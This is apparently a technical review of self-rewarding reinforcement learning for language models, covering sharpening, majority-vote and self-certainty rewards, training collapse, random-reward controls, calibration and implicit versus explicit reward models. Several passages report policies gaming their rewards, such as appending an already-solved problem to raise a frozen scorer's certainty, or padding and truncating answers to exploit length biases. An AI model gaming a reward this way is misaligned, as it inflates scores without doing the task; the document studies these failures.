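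How far this reinforcement goes depends on whether developers update the reward and the reference between rounds. If both stay fixed at the starting policy, training approaches a policy proportional to π_ref to the power 1 + 1/β. If the reward follows the current policy while the reference stays fixed, a policy proportional to π_ref to the power a becomes one with the power 1 + a/β in the next round. With β = 2, the exponents rise from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and approach 2, so the probability of the common wrong answer never exceeds 0.66. With β = 1, the exponent grows by one each round without limit. A strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model can therefore limit the damage, but it cannot turn that damage into an improvement.

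Majority vote has much the same effect. Each exact update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β). In the example, the probability of the common wrong answer rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then 0.88. He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up giving only the initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes during training and each update raises its probability. Different solutions that reach this answer keep their relative probabilities, whereas a log-probability reward also concentrates probability on one wording. He and colleagues extend the analysis to the other self-rewards in their classification and conclude that all of them sharpen the initial distribution.

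### When likely and good coincide

A little more sharpening raises a policy's average quality on a given prompt if better responses tend to have above-average log-probability, and lowers it if their log-probability tends to be below average. For policies proportional to π_ref to the power s, where each response has some quality q, increasing s changes average quality at a rate equal to the covariance of q and log π_ref under the current policy. In the example the covariance is negative, so the right answer becomes less probable from the first round.

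Sharpening helps when a model's errors are scattered. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A sampled story contains ten mistakes on average, but the most probable story contains none, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Sharpening this model therefore reduces its spelling mistakes. It can also reduce errors in long calculations, where many different slips are possible but each is rare, while correct solutions agree on the result.

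The covariance can also change sign during training. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.42, the right one has 0.40, and eighteen other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Repeated squaring takes the right answer from 0.40 to 0.47, then to 0.45, 0.40, 0.31 and 0.17. The first round improves accuracy by removing almost all the probability from the eighteen rare answers. After that, only the two leading answers remain, and each further round increases the wrong one's slight lead. Experiments in which accuracy rises and later falls are consistent with this mechanism. If training continues to the limit, accuracy on a set of problems equals the share for which the starting policy's most probable answer was correct.

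A model's most probable response to an open-ended prompt can be very poor. Yoshida and colleagues searched exhaustively for the most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts. For the seven-billion-parameter base version of LLaMA, that response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on complete answers, and some of the non-empty responses just repeated part of the prompt.

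Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model would have this problem. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2^100 equally good abstracts, but a tiny share of the training data contains one of ten bad outputs instead. Probability is spread across so many good abstracts that a bad output becomes the most probable one once the contaminated share exceeds about 8 in 10^30. This threshold falls as the number of good answers to a prompt grows.

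In ordinary use this does little harm, because sampling almost never produces such an output. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) examined 1,000 samples per sentence from translation systems and found no excess repetition and only a slight length bias, although the same systems' most probable outputs had both faults. Exact sharpening would make these faults appear in samples too. If 10^30 good responses share almost all the probability equally and an empty response has a probability of one in a million, squaring gives the good responses a combined weight of 10^−30 and the empty one a weight of 10^−12. A single exact round at β = 1 would therefore make the policy give an empty response to almost every prompt. Real training has some protection because it learns from a limited number of samples, which would rarely include the empty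 response at first. That protection weakens as training makes short or repetitive responses more common among the samples.

### Knowledge that sampling does not reach

Huang and colleagues reply that a model's likelihoods may contain useful knowledge that the model cannot use when generating, because scoring responses is much easier than finding the most probable one. Training on high-scoring samples teaches the policy to produce in one sample what would otherwise take a search over many. On this view, sharpening does more than repeat what the model already does, because it saves computation.

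Huang and colleagues define a sharpened model as one that gives nearly all its probability to the starting model's most probable response on nearly all prompts. They prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to sampling and scoring needs a number of samples proportional to the coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the starting model's probability of that response. If that probability is 5% on every prompt, the coefficient is 20, and it takes around 20 samples per prompt to see the response once. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples needs close to this minimum number of samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can need far fewer, but only if the space of possible policies has a helpful structure.

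Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the most probable of 50 samples per prompt. Compared with greedy decoding from the untrained model, which takes the likeliest token at each step, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by a relative 19% on the MATH problems, 12% on logic questions with yes-or-no answers, and 2% on grade-school arithmetic. For a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH, the relative gain was 9%, with a standard error or spread of more than five points across three runs. They chose these combinations of model and task because selecting the likeliest sample had already worked well on them, and they report the best checkpoint from each run. The results show that sharpening can be useful, but give little indication of how often it will be.

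This reply limits the argument against self-reward but doesn't refute it. Huang and colleagues state that their framework assumes the most probable response is a useful form of hidden knowledge. On prompts where that assumption holds, the covariance between log-probability and quality tends to be positive, and sharpening improves the model's responses. Where the model has absorbed a common misconception, the same procedure makes it produce the misconception more readily.

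### What the iteration theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues go further and argue that repeating the process overcomes a poor starting model. They measure the quality of the start by the policy condition number:

κₜ = the average over prompts of 1 / πₜ(yₜ* | x)

Here πₜ is the policy after t rounds and yₜ* is that policy's most probable response. The number is 1 for a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, and large for one that spreads its probability over many responses. It has the same form as Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, recomputed for each new policy.

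Their first result concerns a single round with n training examples. It says that, for some difficult problem, every self-rewarding algorithm fails on at least a certain share of prompts, roughly

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. A prompt counts as a failure if the new policy gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half. For long text the requirement is enormous. If a model gives no token more than 90% along a favourite response of 300 tokens, κ₀ is at least 50 trillion, and n would have to be of a similar size. Practical methods manage with thousands of examples because they do not need half the probability to rest on one exact string.

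The second result covers T rounds, each starting from the policy of the round before. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

In this bound, c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the next most likely. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration first makes the model internally consistent, which removes the influence of a poor start, and then lets it learn efficiently from more data.

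Neither bound refers to a correct answer. Success means that the policy concentrates on y*, the answer the policy itself rates most likely. In the example with three answers, κ falls from 2 to 1.52, 1.15 and 1.02 over three rounds, which counts as steady improvement by this measure, while the probability of the right answer falls from 0.30 to 0.02. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" would leave every quantity in the theorem unchanged. Fu and colleagues note that the early rounds do not fit any external preference, but they also present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem does not support that claim, because a policy that has fully amplified a bias still satisfies the theorem.

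Even the claim that the starting point stops mattering is weaker than it looks. Fu and colleagues define c as a minimum over all rounds, including round 0, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that vanishes was therefore never larger than the 1/√c term that remains. If the starting model has low confidence, c is small and stays in the bound however many rounds follow. Leaving round 0 out of the definition would avoid this overlap, but the theorem would then assume that the later policies are reasonably confident, which is much of what it is meant to prove.

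The theorem also requires β to be no larger than about 1/√n. (The paper places β inconsistently; here it is the weight of the KL penalty, as in the paper's loss.) With 10,000 examples, that suggests a β of around 0.01, which makes the exponent 1 + 1/β equal to 101. Raising a policy's probabilities to the 101st power will concentrate it almost at once on its most probable response, whatever that response is.

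### Errors independent of the policy's

A better signal's errors must be independent of the policy's, meaning that the signal is equally likely to mislabel a pair whether or not the policy ranks that pair correctly. High accuracy alone does not ensure this, because two equally accurate scorers can differ in how often they are wrong on the same pairs as the policy.

Suppose a policy gives the better response the higher score in 70 of 100 preference pairs. Labelling the pairs with the policy's own scores corrects none of the 30 failures. A scorer that is also right 70% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the policy's, corrects 21 of the 30 failures and mislabels 21 of the 70 successes. A third scorer that is equally accurate but makes mostly the same errors as the policy might correct only 6 failures and mislabel 6 successes.

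| Source of labels (each 70% accurate) | Failures corrected | Successes mislabelled | Pairs where it agrees with the policy | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70% |
| Scorer with mostly shared errors | 6 | 6 | 88 | 73% |
| Independent scorer | 21 | 21 | 58 | 84% |

The independent labels contain as many mistakes as the policy's own but are much more useful for training. Suppose the policy's 30 mistakes all favour a long, padded response over a short, correct one. The independent labels favour the correct response in 21 of those pairs and the padded one in 9, so on balance they train the policy against its bias. In the 70 pairs the policy labels correctly, the independent labels are right in 49 and wrong in 21, so training on them also helps there. When the policy learns from many similar pairs, independent mistakes partly cancel out, whereas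 the policy's own mistakes all reinforce the same bias.

Keeping only the pairs on which the policy and the scorer agree raises label accuracy from 70% to 84%, since 49 of these 58 pairs are labelled correctly. But it also discards all 21 corrections, because the scorer can correct the policy only where the two disagree. Every remaining pair has the label the policy would have given it, so training on these pairs strengthens the policy's existing rankings, including the 9 wrong ones. Label accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of how much a policy can learn from a dataset.

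The scorer can correct the policy only on the other 42 pairs, where the two disagree. Because they are equally accurate, the scorer is right on exactly half of these pairs, and a disagreement doesn't show which one is right. An independent scorer with 90% accuracy would disagree with the policy on 34 pairs and be right on 27 of them, or 79%. Adding a second independent scorer also helps. If both scorers are 70% accurate and independent of each other, they both disagree with the policy on about 21 pairs and are right on 70% of those.

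Using a different language model as the scorer does not guarantee that its errors are independent of those of the model being trained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models both erred at random, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, but real models did so considerably more often. Two related Llama models, one of them extended to handle images, chose the same wrong option in 97% of the cases where both erred. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were both accurate, so the best available scorer may share many of the trained model's mistakes.

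Polling many models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Also, any group of sensible forecasters will err together when something unlikely happens. A judge model may also prefer text like its own.

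A scorer's errors are more plausibly independent of the model's when the score comes from a different kind of process. He and colleagues point out that a compiler's result for a given program does not depend on the state of the model that wrote it. But independence measured before training may not last, because a policy trained against a fixed scorer moves towards whatever that scorer overrates. The mistakes that remain are increasingly ones that the policy and the scorer share.

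## What happens when models are trained on their own confidence

Rewarding a model for its own confidence can raise its mathematics scores almost as much as rewarding correct answers, at least for the first few dozen training updates. Researchers disagree about how long the improvement lasts, which models show it, and how much of it depends on what the reward measures.

### Self-certainty in place of known answers

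Zhao and colleagues named their method Intuitor: GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. They trained two small base models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. Each update used 128 problems with seven responses each, and β was 0.005. They also ran ordinary GRPO with the same settings and, for the larger model, a version that rewarded the most common answer. The larger model's scores, in percent, were:

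| Test | Before training | Known answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (harder problems) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 37.7 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.9 |

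Self-certainty scored slightly lower than GRPO on MATH500, by 2.4 points, or 12 problems out of 500, though Zhao and colleagues describe the mathematics results as matching GRPO. It reached 64.4% with 14 responses per problem, but the GRPO score in the table comes from runs with seven responses per problem.

The gains on code are more surprising, because the training problems were all mathematics. But the LiveCodeBench gain depended on the KL penalty. The score was 8.1% with the penalty's coefficient, β, at 0 and 9.0% with it at 0.0001, no better than before training, while MATH500 moved by less than two points. CRUXEval-O improved at every value of β tested.

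The smaller model's arithmetic score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, compared with 74.7% when trained with known answers. Much of the gain came from learning to answer at all, because before training the model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for self-certainty raised its MATH500 score from 63.6% to 75.0%, as did rewarding it for matching known answers. Under the original settings, the model would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. To get these results, Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the system prompt, lower the learning rate and sample 16 responses per problem.

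One experiment compared self-certainty scores from the frozen starting model with scores from the current policy. With the frozen model, the policy had learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict, which raised the average certainty, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen with scores from the current policy. A frozen scorer limits sharpening in the exact calculation for log-probability, but here the policy could exploit the scorer because it stayed fixed.

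### Confidence in the final answer

Du and colleagues mostly tested answer confidence as a way to judge finished solutions. On their ten-solution test, confidence from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model achieved 27%, better than eight of the ten trained reward models that score whole solutions and all the models that score each step. The two best trained models reached 37.3% and 34.0%. Confidence from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 40.2%, better than any of the trained models, but most of those had eight billion parameters or fewer.

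Across eight Llama and Qwen models, accuracy on this test correlated at 0.83 with each model's score on MATH. Answer confidence is therefore most useful when the model can already solve the problems. It also requires a final answer that a program can locate.

Du and colleagues write that their DPO training works "without requiring external annotations", although it relies on known answers to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. It keeps the pairs with the largest gap in confidence between the two solutions. The first round of training raised accuracy on the ten-solution test from 27.1% to 36.0%, and the second raised it to 38.7%. These results support combining confidence with correctness labels, not self-reward alone.

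### Early gains and later decline

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen base models with each of three self-rewards: self-certainty, negative entropy and average log-probability per token. Scores generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below where they started. Some runs broke down completely, with a sudden drop in response length. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra mathematical training, was an exception and kept improving.

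They then examined what had improved. A grader gives credit only if the answer appears in the required format, so they counted right answers in and out of that format for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500:

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The number of answers that earned credit rose by 28 in the first 20 updates, while the number of right answers fell by two. So the whole early gain in this run came from formatting. By update 40 the model was getting fewer problems right. (The paper's text gives 235 right answers at that point, but its itemised counts add up to 261.)

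Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. These words tend to come at uncertain points, so a reward for certainty discourages them. Over 80 updates with self-certainty as the reward, their frequency more than halved in Qwen2.5-3B but fell by only about a sixth in Qwen3-4B. The loss of these words is only correlated with the decline, and the experiment did not test whether putting them back would restore accuracy.

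Zhao and colleagues saw no such decline when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty for two full passes through the data, which took well over 100 updates. Both groups used the same model, problems and β, and nearly the same number of responses per problem, so the difference in results must come from another part of the set-up, such as the prompt, the learning rate or the training software. The prompt is a plausible cause, since Zhao and colleagues found that changing it helped stabilise their larger models.

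Instruction-tuned models, which have already been fine-tuned on sample answers, gained little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The researchers averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the tuned model improved significantly, while the 20% mixture and the tuned model itself improved little or not at all. The mixtures that improved also started with higher entropy. Low entropy may leave nothing to sharpen, but instruction tuning also teaches the answer format, and learning that format is the main source of the early gain.

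He and colleagues trained for longer. Their main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty and tested it on problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. Majority-vote training at first matched or exceeded training with known answers. Later, a growing share of responses agreed with the majority vote, but the votes became less accurate and test scores fell, a pattern researchers call collapse.

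One experiment varied four settings to see whether better engineering would prevent collapse. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates relied on responses from an outdated policy. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Using more responses in each vote made collapse happen sooner. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, whereas runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer more consistently, whether or not it is correct. The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

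He et al. conclude that self-rewards always collapse eventually, but their results for self-certainty are less clear. Training with it stayed stable regardless of the number of responses, though it brought little improvement, and a KL penalty appeared to prevent collapse altogether.

### How each reward fails

All these rewards sharpen the policy, but the quickest way to raise the score is different for each. He et al. compared five of them on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each one. Zhao et al. had already tried several of the same rewards on Qwen2.5 models.

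| Reward | He and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse in one pass | Stable for two passes |
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse in one pass | Close to known answers |
| Probability of the whole response, or its logarithm | Very short answers | Very short answers, rapid collapse |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetition | Overlong answers, unstable training |
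| Negative entropy | Repetition | The same character for every prompt (1.5B); steady decline after an early peak (3B) |

The policy thus learns the length bias in each formula, stopping early when rewarded for total log-probability and padding when rewarded for the average. Both laboratories observed these two failures, using different models and software, so they are among the best-supported results on self-reward.

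Majority voting doesn't reward padding or repetition, but it can still fail by making the policy converge on a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues also tried maximising self-certainty directly through the loss instead of using it to rank the responses in a group. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, so the training algorithm matters as well as the score.

### Single problems and small datasets

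To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked each model's answer when it always picked the most likely token. In 22 cases the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. Whether training pushed the model towards a right or wrong answer depended mainly on whether the highest-scoring of the eight sampled responses was usually correct.

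Sharpening a model on one problem also changed its answers to others. He and colleagues took six problems for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong, trained on each one separately, and tested the model on two problems outside this group. It went from wrong to right on both. However, both had also flipped to right in the earlier experiment, so they were already known to respond well to sharpening. Two favourable cases are not enough to show how often training on one problem helps with others.

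He et al. ran 600 updates using majority vote on training sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the starting model supports this, as it was only 0.057 after 600 updates on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. Another possible explanation is that GRPO stops learning from a problem once every response to it gives the same answer. With 32 problems, the responses soon agree almost completely on all of them, leaving little to learn from, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the responses still disagree.

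Small datasets suit test-time training, where developers train a model on the questions it has to answer, without the answers. He et al. did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Scores on those problems and on AIME 2024 improved and did not later drop.

They then picked 32 problems on which the starting model's majority vote was wrong and more than 40% of 64 samples gave that wrong answer. At most one or two of the majority votes were right early in training, and none were after 100 steps. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up, so the gains did not come from learning the right answers to the training problems. They could have come from better formatting, or from sharpening that spread to problems where the model's most common answer was right.

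One further result is hard to reconcile with the theory. He and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with majority vote. The larger model's accuracy per sample reached 68.1%, although a vote among 1,024 samples from the model before training was right only 50.8% of the time. For the smaller model, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. Training that only reinforced the initial majority answers could not do better than the initial vote, so the majority answer must have changed on several problems. This breaks an assumption of He and colleagues' convergence theorem. They interpret the result as evidence of a real gain in ability, but it comes from one model series and 30 well-known competition problems, and there are specific reasons to be cautious about results with Qwen2.5-Math.

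### Random and wrong rewards as a control

A rise in test scores after training with a self-reward does not prove that the reward was informative. Training also changes formatting, response length and entropy, and might do so with any reward. One way to check is to repeat the run with a reward that contains no information about correctness.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using five different rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, 27.1 when they rewarded the majority answer, 24.1 when they rewarded answers that matched an incorrect label, 21.4 when they gave rewards at random, and 13.8 when they rewarded any response in the right format.

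Majority-vote rewards improved this model by only 5.7 points more than random rewards did. Without the random-reward comparison, a researcher might have credited the vote with the full 27.1-point gain. The same caution applies to He and colleagues' result with 32 wrong votes, which also came from a Qwen model. A run with random rewards on the same problems would show how much the votes contributed.

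Random rewards can change a policy even though their advantages average out to zero. *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to the clip in GRPO, which removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far from its value when the response was sampled. Suppose the clip allows a 20% change either way. A token with a probability of 0.95 can never rise by 20%, because probabilities stop at 1, so the clip never blocks an upward push. It does block further downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.76. A token at 0.05 meets limits on both sides, at 0.06 and 0.04. Random pushes therefore tend to raise the tokens that were already likely, which sharpens the policy. The clip has no effect if there is only one update per batch of samples, because the probabilities have not yet moved.

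Sharpening raises accuracy only if the model's habits were already good, and explanations of what Qwen2.5-Math had learned differ. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to data contamination, meaning that the model had seen test problems during its original training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training activates memorised answers, and tries to locate the layers responsible. But it treats every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion, since better formatting can also make a wrong answer right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that are not in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and concludes that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy.

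Part of the gain may not need training. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same research group found a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, it is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more generally to the baselines in such papers. They argue that before a paper claims better reasoning, its trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no further training.

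Zhao and colleagues also ran the random-reward control on Qwen2.5-3B, and performance fell sharply. So their gains on that model depended on self-certainty, and random rewards do not help every Qwen model. The control cannot show whether training on self-certainty improved the model's mathematics or its formatting. Zhang and colleagues' counts from the same base model suggest that formatting accounted for a large part of the gains.

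### Loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 60% probability are right 60% of the time. Sharpening pushes confidence towards 100% whether or not the answers improve.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 60% on each of 100 problems, and that answer is right on 60 of them. On the other 40, it gives the right answer a probability of 20%. A single sample is right 44% of the time on average. Complete sharpening puts all the probability on the top answer, which raises accuracy to 60% and confidence to 100%. Accuracy improves by 16 points, but the model was calibrated before training and its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 40 points.

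In long training runs by He and colleagues, agreement between samples rose as accuracy fell. In the run on 32 problems where the majority vote was wrong, the responses moved towards complete agreement while every majority vote stayed wrong. Anyone using agreement to decide which answers to trust would have been most misled on those problems.

Zhao and colleagues report a more favourable result. On MATH500, training with self-certainty separated the self-certainty of right and wrong answers more clearly than training with known answers did, although average confidence rose in both cases. This measures how well confidence ranks answers, which is different from calibration. If a model gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 97%, the ranking is perfect but the model is still badly overconfident in its wrong answers. Good ranking is enough for choosing among samples, but deciding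 when to answer "I don't know" requires either calibrated confidence or a separate step to correct the model's confidence.

### Combining rewards

Combining two self-rewards that fail in different ways might offset each other's biases. Raw log-probability favours short answers and its per-token average favours padding, so a weighted sum could keep length under control. Both still favour answers to which the policy already assigns high probability, so neither would correct a confident mistake.

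He and colleagues' survey of methods includes a combination of this kind, Co-Reward. The model answers both the original question and a rephrased version, and a response earns one point for each of the two majority answers it matches. This penalises answers that depend on the exact wording. But if a misconception leads most responses to the same wrong answer on both versions, that answer earns the full reward. Co-Reward was not among the five rewards that He and colleagues trained side by side, so their comparison doesn't show whether it delays collapse.

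Zhao and colleagues tried combining self-certainty with known answers. Averaging the two advantages gave 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% for known answers alone. One pass with self-certainty followed by one with known answers worked better, reaching 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with known answers. The difference is 14 problems on a single test with one model, but the order makes sense, because self-certainty can quickly train a base model to give readable answers before training switches to the more informative reward.

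### Results across model families

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, but Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Llama's score on MATH problems rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% when it was trained with known answers. OLMo's score rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% with known answers. OLMo's training data is public, so hidden contamination is less of a concern. Both models had already been fine-tuned on sample answers, so their gains are evidence against a general rule that such models cannot benefit. The base version of the Llama model scored near zero before and after training.

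Collapse appears in several model families too. In majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A fine-tuned Llama model improved at first and collapsed later. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Larger models were not necessarily more stable, since Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

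The model families differ most in how they respond to random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 improved only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama 3.1 improved only when the rewards carried some information.

| Finding | Models behind it |
|---|---|
| Self-reward can raise mathematics scores early on | Qwen, Llama, OLMo |
| Long majority-vote training usually ends in collapse | Qwen, Llama, OLMo |
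| Random rewards can produce large gains | Some Qwen models; not Llama or OLMo |
| Instruction-tuned models gain little | Qwen; one Llama model is a counterexample |
| Small datasets prevent collapse, and wrong votes can help | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training can beat the model's initial majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math |

He et al. measured when models collapse using the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with known answers. The collapse step predicted these gains more reliably than the usual predictor, the gap between a model's accuracy on one attempt and its success rate over 256 attempts. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than fully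 training all seven models.

He and colleagues also say that the test needs no known answers, but their definition of reward accuracy requires them, because it compares each vote-based reward with the reward a known answer would give. A developer without answers would need a substitute, such as the step at which the responses become nearly unanimous, and a good reasoning model might become nearly unanimous because its answers are correct. In the faster version, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195, so the test clearly separates weak candidates from strong ones, but seven models are too few to trust its ranking within either group.

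## Reading the reward from the policy or from a separate scoring head

Preference labels from people or another model add information that a self-reward cannot supply. Researchers can use the same labels, starting network and loss to train both DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model, which lets them test whether the form of the score matters by itself.

### Two scores from one network

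A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own list, U_v. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the hidden state and U_v entry by entry for each token and adds up the products. It then converts the totals for all tokens into probabilities.

An explicit reward model replaces these many lists with a single one, u, and compares it with h(x, y), the hidden state at the end of the response:

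r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The implicit reward, β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], keeps the original lists, because it comes from the token probabilities.

The explicit score uses the same list u for every response, while the implicit score uses the list for each token in the response, so it depends directly on the choice of words. If two responses mean the same thing and have similar hidden states, their explicit scores will be similar, but their implicit scores may not be.

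### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Lin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit rewards in 2024, using three Gemma and Mistral models of two to seven billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, so random guessing would score 50%. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of runs when the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and in 95% of runs when they came from other datasets. Across five combinations of training and test data, which covered ten unfamiliar test sets, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

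They also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but took new responses from Llama 3 models and had GPT-4 label them. The explicit reward was more accurate in both. The second test is closer to preference optimisation, where the policy's responses change as it trains.

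These few points of accuracy affected the policies trained with the scores. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model had a 10.1% win rate on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds of training on new responses raised it to 13.9% when the explicit reward labelled the responses and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tülu 3's eight-billion-parameter DPO model averages 55.4 on it, while four explicit reward models of similar size score between 61.9 and 70.0. These models had different training data, so the form of the reward may explain only part of the gap. Even Lin and colleagues trained the two forms differently, making one pass through the data for the explicit reward and two for DPO.

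### How one update affects other responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. They calculated how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response, ȳ, to a prompt x̄. To keep the mathematics manageable, they froze the hidden states, so that training could change only u or the lists U_v. For the explicit reward, the change is

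Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η · g · h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)]

Here η is the learning rate and g is a weight that is large when the model ranks the training pair incorrectly. The score of ȳ rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The words in ȳ affect this change only through the hidden state, so training on "sure" can raise the score of "certainly" even if "certainly" never appears in the training data.

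For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over all pairings of a token in the new response with a token in the training pair. Each pairing contributes the alignment between the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. Pairings with the chosen response count positively and those with the rejected response negatively. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the training response, the coefficient is

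ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − p_b(a) − p_a(b) + Σᵥ p_a(v) · p_b(v)

where p_a is the model's distribution over next tokens at a's position and p_b the one at b's position. If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and the chosen response's gain carries over to the new one. If they differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, ρ tends to be negative. Synonyms often meet this condition, so training on one can lower the score of the other.

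Suppose a model answers a prompt with "sure" 40% of the time, "certainly" 30%, "no" 20% and "never" 10%, and a training pair marks "sure" as chosen and "no" as rejected. All four answers follow the same prompt, so the hidden state is the same and only the coefficients differ:

| Answer | ρ with "sure" | ρ with "no" | Net change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| certainly | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
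| no | −0.3 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
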